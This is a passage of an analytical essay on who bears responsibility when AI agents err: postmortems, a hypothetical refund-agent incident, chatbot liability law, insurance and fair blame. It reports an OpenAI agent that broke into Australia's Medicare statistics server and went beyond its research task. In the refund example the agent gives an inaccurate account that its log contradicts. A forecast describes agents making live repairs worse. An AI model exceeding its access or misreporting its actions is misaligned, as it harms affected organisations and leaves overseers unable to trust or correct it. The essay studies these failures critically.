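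Investigators who use AI to read records should publish the instructions they gave the model and its results on cases where the answer was already known. A person should read the original record behind every important finding. If the budget allows, a model from a different company should read some of the records.

### Agents as first responders

Some companies also want agents to handle incidents as they happen. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that agents are helping smaller teams find the causes of failures. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking the company's model Claude why about 44 tests were not running. Within minutes, Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a new feature that morning. The timing was a useful lead, and switching the feature off again would test whether it was the cause.

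Evidence from another Anthropic engineer suggests that AI is weakest at this step from timing to cause. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) told a conference in London that AI is superhuman at observing logs but struggles to separate causation from correlation. According to daily.dev's summary of a news report on the talk, Claude mistook a broken cache for a lack of capacity. The cache stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. When it fails, every request takes more work and the servers look overloaded. Adding servers then seems sensible, but it leaves the fault in place.

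The same summary reports that Claude's postmortems were readable but shallow and missed the true causes. This is especially risky because managers often judge a postmortem by how well it reads. Palcuie also described a success, in which Claude caught fraud that people would have missed, and he wants companies to keep training human engineers. His criticism is more credible because he has no obvious reason to talk down his employer's product, but it rests on one engineer's examples rather than a measured error rate.

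In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, responds to Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should answer every alert first and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but to do so they need permission to change live systems. He predicts that they will one day meet a problem too complex for them, try to repair it and make it worse. People will then join late, have to understand both the original fault and the failed repairs, and perhaps fight agents that are still making changes.

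This is a forecast, which he supports with an argument about complex control systems rather than a count of cases. It is plausible because Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising the limits of its ability, and self-escalation for refunds is unreliable for the same reason. An organisation that lets agents make repairs should record their actions in the same timeline as the fault, and its emergency stop must also halt them.

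### Blamelessness and the missing owner

A blameless postmortem of an agent's mistake can end with nobody answerable, because punishing the agent is useless and the reviewers have promised not to punish the people. Investigators can then stop at "the agent misread the policy", as they used to stop at "human error", before they reach whoever gave the agent the policy.

OpenAI's report partly supports this objection. It attributes the advice of 27 June to "on-call response staff" without explaining who could have overruled them. OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, but its plan includes no named owners or completion dates for its actions. Publishing the names of on-call engineers would be unfair and would teach their colleagues to keep quiet. Naming the executive responsible for each remedy would avoid both problems, and OpenAI may well have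 done this internally.

The best response is to hold two reviews, one to prevent further incidents and one to decide liability. Aviation already separates these tasks: under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, accident investigators aim to prevent accidents and do not apportion blame, while separate proceedings deal with liability.

| | Learning review | Accountability review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why the steps made sense and what to change | Decide whether the owner and other decision-makers met their duties |
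| Run by | Someone with no power over the participants' pay or jobs | Someone senior to the owner who did not approve the arrangement |
| Evidence | Interviews, logs, reruns | The register, permissions, dated decisions and the agreed timeline |
| Result | Actions with owners and dates | A judgement on each decision, given what the person knew then |

The interview notes should stay in the learning review, while the timeline and system records can go to both reviews. An engineer can then safely admit to misreading a screen, and the owner still has to explain why one person could release new rules alone.

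Keeping the two reviews separate is hard. Staff may doubt the separation if a colleague loses her job a week after speaking freely, and a court may order the company to hand over the notes. In a small company, the same three people may have to run both reviews. Blamelessness also should not protect someone who falsified a record or hid what happened. Even so, a company that holds only one review has to choose between encouraging candour and judging conduct. Candour matters more than usual when an agent is involved, because the staff may be the only reliable witnesses to why the agent had the powers it did.

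### The refund agent's postmortem

Suppose the faulty update reaches the retailer's refund agent at two in the morning on Tuesday 9 February 2027. The automatic halt is working, and nobody is at the desk.

| Time | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A scheduled release replaces the agent's rules with an old copy | The engineer scheduled it at 16:20 the day before |
| 02:14 | The agent has refused 7 of 20 requests, one short of the threshold | Nobody is watching |
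| 02:29 | It refuses 9 of the next 20; the payment system suspends it and sends an alert | The alert goes to an empty desk |
| 08:00 | About 460 requests are waiting | The team leader reads the alert and calls Shah |
| 08:50 | The monitoring team's store receives copies of the evidence | The engineer finds the old rules |
| 09:40 | The agent restarts with the correct rules | Shah authorises the restart |
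| 10:15 | The agent has cleared the queue | A clerk has paid the customers whom the agent wrongly refused |

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Impact | The agent wrongly refused 12 valid claims worth 480 pounds. About 600 other requests waited, the longest for 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Who approved it | Nobody approved the 12 refusals. The engineer released the rules alone. The deployment system let him because the IT team had classed the rules as data, not code, and Shah had accepted this in October |
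| Contributing causes | The old rules had a 14-day limit with no exception for faulty goods; no test compared new rules with old decisions; nobody receives alerts at night |
| The agent's explanation | It stated that one customer had sent no proof of a fault. The log shows that it had opened her photograph, so we did not rely on its account |
| Test of the cause | An AI log reader blamed late returns after the January sales, but the requests were no later than usual. We reran the 40 requests five times with each set of rules. The agent refused 15 to 17 with the old rules and 3 to 5 with the current ones |
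| Evidence kept | Model version, instructions, both sets of rules, the 40 requests and the payment log |
| Not established | How the old copy got into the release. The release tool does not record where files come from |
| Accountability review | The managing director, by 26 February, because Shah and the finance director both accepted the agent's risks. He will see this timeline but not the interview notes |

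| Action | Owner | Date | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second person's approval for any change to the rules | Head of IT | 19 February | The system blocks a trial release by one person |
| Run 200 past requests through new rules before release, and hold the release if refusals change by more than 5 percentage points | The engineer | 26 February | The test stops the old rules |
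| Record the source of every file in a release | Head of IT | 26 February | An auditor traces three files |
| Decide whether to pay someone to answer alerts at night | Shah and the finance director | 5 March | A dated decision with reasons |

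## Deciding who bears the consequences

A clerk has already paid the 12 customers whom the refund agent wrongly refused. The managing director has until 26 February to decide whether the supplier owes the retailer anything for the faulty update, whether an insurer would pay, and whether the engineer or Priya Shah should be penalised. His decisions don't affect what the retailer owes its customers.

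### The company's debt to its customers

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within the week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay the difference.

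British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The well-known description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, is tribunal member Christopher Rivers's interpretation of that argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

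Rivers then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. It did not explain why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. Rivers awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 dollars.

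The decision binds no other court. Business Law Today acknowledges that it "is not a court decision". In an email to colleagues five days after the ruling, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) thought it analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms the airline relied on. The ruling therefore leaves open how much testing would count as reasonable care, and a company with good test results might win on that point.

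In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 normally gives shoppers 30 days to reject faulty goods and get their money back. The kettle failed on its twentieth day, so the retailer owes the refund however carefully it tested the agent. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

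California has barred the airline's argument by statute. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue for the same rule in public bodies. They believe that "ethics sinks", their term for something like Davies's accountability sinks, result from decisions about the technology and the institution, so people who design an organisation that way are plainly negligent. Their argument is theoretical and they present no data, but they agree with Rivers that "the system did it" describes a choice somebody made.

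### Suppliers and insurers

A company that has compensated its customers may try to recover the money from its software supplier. Standard business contracts commonly cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the company paid over the previous 12 months. They also tend to exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and they rarely guarantee that an AI system's output will be accurate. Several large AI companies do promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that does little to help a retailer recover the cost of refunds.

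If the retailer pays 5,000 pounds a month for its agent, the cap is 60,000 pounds. The agent's ordinary mistakes involve about 876,000 pounds a year. Even if the supplier were at fault for all of them, the retailer could recover less than 7 per cent of that amount. In practice, the retailer could prove very little against the supplier, because Shah accepted a 3 per cent error rate in writing and the retailer's own staff entered the 14-day limit.

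The law overrides some of these terms. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and limits in its standard terms generally have to be reasonable. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so a company that has lost money has to rely on its contract.

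Insurance also has gaps. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Specialist cover is available, such as a policy that the insurance company Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, which pays certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. That policy would not cover an agent that makes the expected 3 per cent of mistakes. It might cover a sudden fault, but 480 pounds is almost certainly below any excess the retailer would have to pay first.

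As with automated checks, it is fairly sensible for the deploying company to bear the loss, because it knows what each decision is worth and the supplier does not. The argument is weaker when the supplier changes the model without warning. Shah would do better to negotiate for notice of such changes, a higher liability cap for losses those changes cause, and access to the supplier's logs after an incident than to hope for general compensation.

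### Executives

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime allows regulators to fine individual managers, as they did in a case involving conventional software. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, 81,620 pounds because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figure without testing it would be open to the same criticism.

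How much testing AI needs remains uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms consumers.

Outside finance, British directors have a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence under the Companies Act 2006. They owe it to their company, so a wrongly refused customer cannot sue them for breaching it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a court ruled in 2023 that officers as well as directors must watch for serious risks and report warning signs. Shareholders who sue on this basis have to show bad faith, and carelessness alone is not enough.

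Executives may run a more immediate risk through what they say about AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They allege he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers did nearly all of them by hand. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth over nH Predict also concern a difference between what was promised and what was done, though the defendant there is the company rather than an executive. Shah should therefore be careful about telling customers that "our team reviews every request".

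### The nearest person takes the blame

Employees lower in an organisation have less power over a system and are usually easier to identify. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares their position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the human operator of an automated system takes the moral and legal blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

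One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the control system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Somebody else had designed the panel, which did not show the valve's position, but it was easy to call the accident operator error.

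A person in a crumple zone may also have done something wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. American accident investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that comes with automation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some blame was fair, because she could have watched the road, but the way blame was divided is harder to defend, because Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

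Experiments on how people divide blame give mixed results. In the 2026 study of managers by Emma Wiles and her colleagues, presenting an AI system as an employee moved some accountability from individuals to the system.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that an AI system's answer can also increase the blame on a person. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, they asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge malpractice cases as jurors would. In one case, a radiologist missed a bleed in the brain. About 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the system had missed it too, even though the radiologist made the same mistake both times.

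In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for crashes in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

These cases were hypothetical, and the participants had nothing at stake. Still, the radiology result suggests that a reviewer who wrongly overrules an agent is more exposed than one who wrongly agrees with it. A clerk who senses this will tend to confirm the agent's decisions, and the company will lose the independent judgement it is paying for.

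### A test for fair blame

Matthias's two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, are easier to apply as four questions. Did the person have the information to see that something was wrong, the time to respond, the authority to choose differently, and the practical means to do so? If any answer is no, the company should examine the role of whoever arranged the work that way. The managing director can ask these questions about the team leader who reviews the agent's alerts, the engineer who configures the agent, and Shah, who owns it.

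| Question | Team leader | Engineer | Shah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | None until 08:00, when she read the alert | Partial. The file was open to him, but the release tool did not show where it came from | Yes. She agreed in October that one person could release new rules |
| Time | No. The agent had refused all 12 customers before her shift | Nearly ten hours between scheduling the release and its start | About four months |
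| Authority | Yes, when on duty | Yes, he could delay his own release | Yes, she could insist on a second approver |
| Means | None at home, without an alert | He could read the rules, but had no test to run | She could have the IT team change the deployment system |
| Fair result | No blame | Help to correct the process | Answer for the arrangement |

The team leader called Shah as soon as she saw the alert, so there is nothing to criticise. The engineer could have opened the file and noticed the missing exception for faulty goods, as a careful colleague might have, but nobody had made that part of his job, and a simple test should catch the error. Disciplining him would teach other engineers to have somebody else press the button.

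Shah meets all four conditions for a decision she made months earlier. The finance director also accepted the agent's risks, and the head of IT's team classed the rules as data, so both have to answer for their parts too. In Shah's favour, the automatic halt kept the loss small. The managing director could reasonably record that letting one person release rules was a mistake, and require his consent for any such exception in future. He might cut her bonus if she let the 5 March decision about night cover pass without a good reason.

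The company repays the customers, the engineer and the head of IT correct the release process, and nobody faces disciplinary action. It would be different if the engineer had switched off a test to get home early, or had changed the log afterwards.

The ordinary reviewer is a harder case because her workload also matters. Suppose a clerk approves a 400-pound refund for goods the customer never sent back. She had the order on her screen, four minutes to review it, and the right to refuse, so disciplining her seems fair unless something else was wrong. If this was her fiftieth request of the day, the company already had reason to expect approval fatigue to cause a mistake. A manager who gives a clerk 100 requests and disciplines her for a mistake on the ninetieth is blaming her for a workload the manager assigned.

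Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials give up much of their discretion and follow the organisation's rules, and in exchange carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with those rules. If the retailer tells its clerks to follow the agent except in obvious cases, it has offered them much the same bargain and should not withdraw it after a bad result.

A company has to know who acted before it can decide who bears the consequences. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly distinguish what people had done from what AI agents had done. They recommend giving each agent its own identity rather than letting it work permanently under an employee's. Otherwise, a log may show an engineer's name beside a deletion that an agent made using his account.

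### Judging the process or the result

Consequences are meant to change how people decide next time, but research supports this only under certain conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to an audience. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and has not revealed its own view. People who know what the audience thinks tend to adopt that view, and those who learn of the scrutiny only after deciding put their effort into defending what they did.

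Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished between judging people on how they decided (process accountability) and on how things turned out (outcome accountability). Process accountability usually improved people's thinking more. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, for example, students who expected to be judged on their method were less inclined to put more money into a failing investment than students who expected to be judged on the result.

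A later and much larger test complicates this. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Those judged on outcomes became more accurate than those judged on process, and their lead grew over time. Process accountability, however, encouraged forecasters to share knowledge that helped others. A mixture of the two did fairly well on both accuracy and knowledge sharing. The tournament had many questions with clear answers, so luck could even out. The managing director has only one bad release in February to go on, so luck cannot even out in the same way.

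In *Accountability and automation bias*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems the aid did not flag or to follow its bad advice. The aid was far simpler than a modern AI agent and the sessions were short, but the result suggests that Shah should hold clerks accountable for accuracy, not speed.

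The retailer also has to allow for chance. If two requests with errors reach a clerk in one day, a clerk who catches half of all errors will miss both on one such day in four. Over 50 errors, she would catch about 25 on average, and chance alone would seldom take her below 18. If she catches only 10, something is wrong. The retailer can therefore judge a single missed error by what the clerk did with the information she had, and use her results only when there are enough planted errors to distinguish poor checking from bad luck.

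### How severe the consequences should be

People who stand to lose their own money seem to take fewer risks with other people's. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied this in nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could be personally liable if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), they report that banks run by managers with this protection borrowed more heavily and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This is better evidence for strict liability than most, because the managers did the same job under the same regulators. However, the study covers people who controlled their institutions, and a refunds clerk has no such control.

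The objection to punishing people for errors is that fear changes what they report as well as what they do. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) examined drug errors in eight hospital units. The units with better leadership and more open discussion had higher recorded error rates, apparently because nurses there were willing to admit mistakes. A hospital that punished units for high recorded error rates would have punished some of its best ones. Blameless reviews are based on the same reasoning.

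Harsh penalties can also make people refuse to use a system that works, or use it in a way that protects only themselves. Suppose the retailer fined clerks 20 pounds for each invalid refund they approved and nothing for each valid one they refused. Clerks would soon refuse every doubtful claim. The company would record few wrongful payments, but some customers would lose refunds they were owed. Similarly, a doctor who fears jurors like those in Bernstein's experiment might follow an AI system's warning against her own judgement.

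The evidence fits a rule under which consequences become more severe with a person's control over the agent and with their dishonesty. An owner who sets the agent's limits and can stop it should have something substantial at stake, but a clerk who promptly reports an honest mistake should not. Anyone who hides an incident, falsifies a record or ignores an instruction to stop should expect serious consequences whatever their rank, because those acts prevent the company from learning about other problems. The rule is easier to apply to employees than to a large company, which may be the only party that knows it has done something wrong.

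### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public page. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the government says the website held none.

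| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public tip-offs about security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
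| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for penalties and a regulator |

OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after recording it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach when they met.

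According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Waiting for more facts is a common reason for delay, but a poor one here, because the flaw remained in a live government website in the meantime and somebody else could have used it.

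Most of what Bovens means by accountability happened that day. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Altman declined to attend. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon's seniority was a sign that OpenAI took the matter seriously, though Altman would have attracted far more attention.

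So far, OpenAI has chosen or accepted most of the consequences it has faced, and no authority has fined it. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised publicly a week before the hearing and announced an Australian task force. OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately and to search its tests back to November 2025, which costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day. It has also told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, which helps the recipients.

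No one has faced charges either. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law, which is less certain. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because no law had been broken. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), had urged governments to consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Enforcing existing laws is difficult here because Australia's offence of gaining unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and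 knew it was unauthorised, and the engineers who started the agent may have had no idea what it was doing.

The government wants to close that gap. Its review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its AI model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer have to find an employee who meant to break in. This is close to the fair-blame test applied to a whole company, since liability would depend on what a company such as OpenAI could have done beforehand. A planned regulator could also penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, so it is unlikely to apply to what happened in June.

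The government has been less forthcoming about its own part. Nobody read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and staff then rated the incident's impact "low". Albanese said in September that the investigation would examine why government systems missed the breach. He has since accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone in the agencies was held accountable.

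Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

The penalties will have to account for how easily a company could conceal a breach. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that anyone else will discover a breach. If reporting it promptly would cost 1 million dollars in penalties, the penalty for concealment has to exceed 10 million dollars before reporting becomes cheaper on average. The government expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, but has not yet said how long they will have to report.
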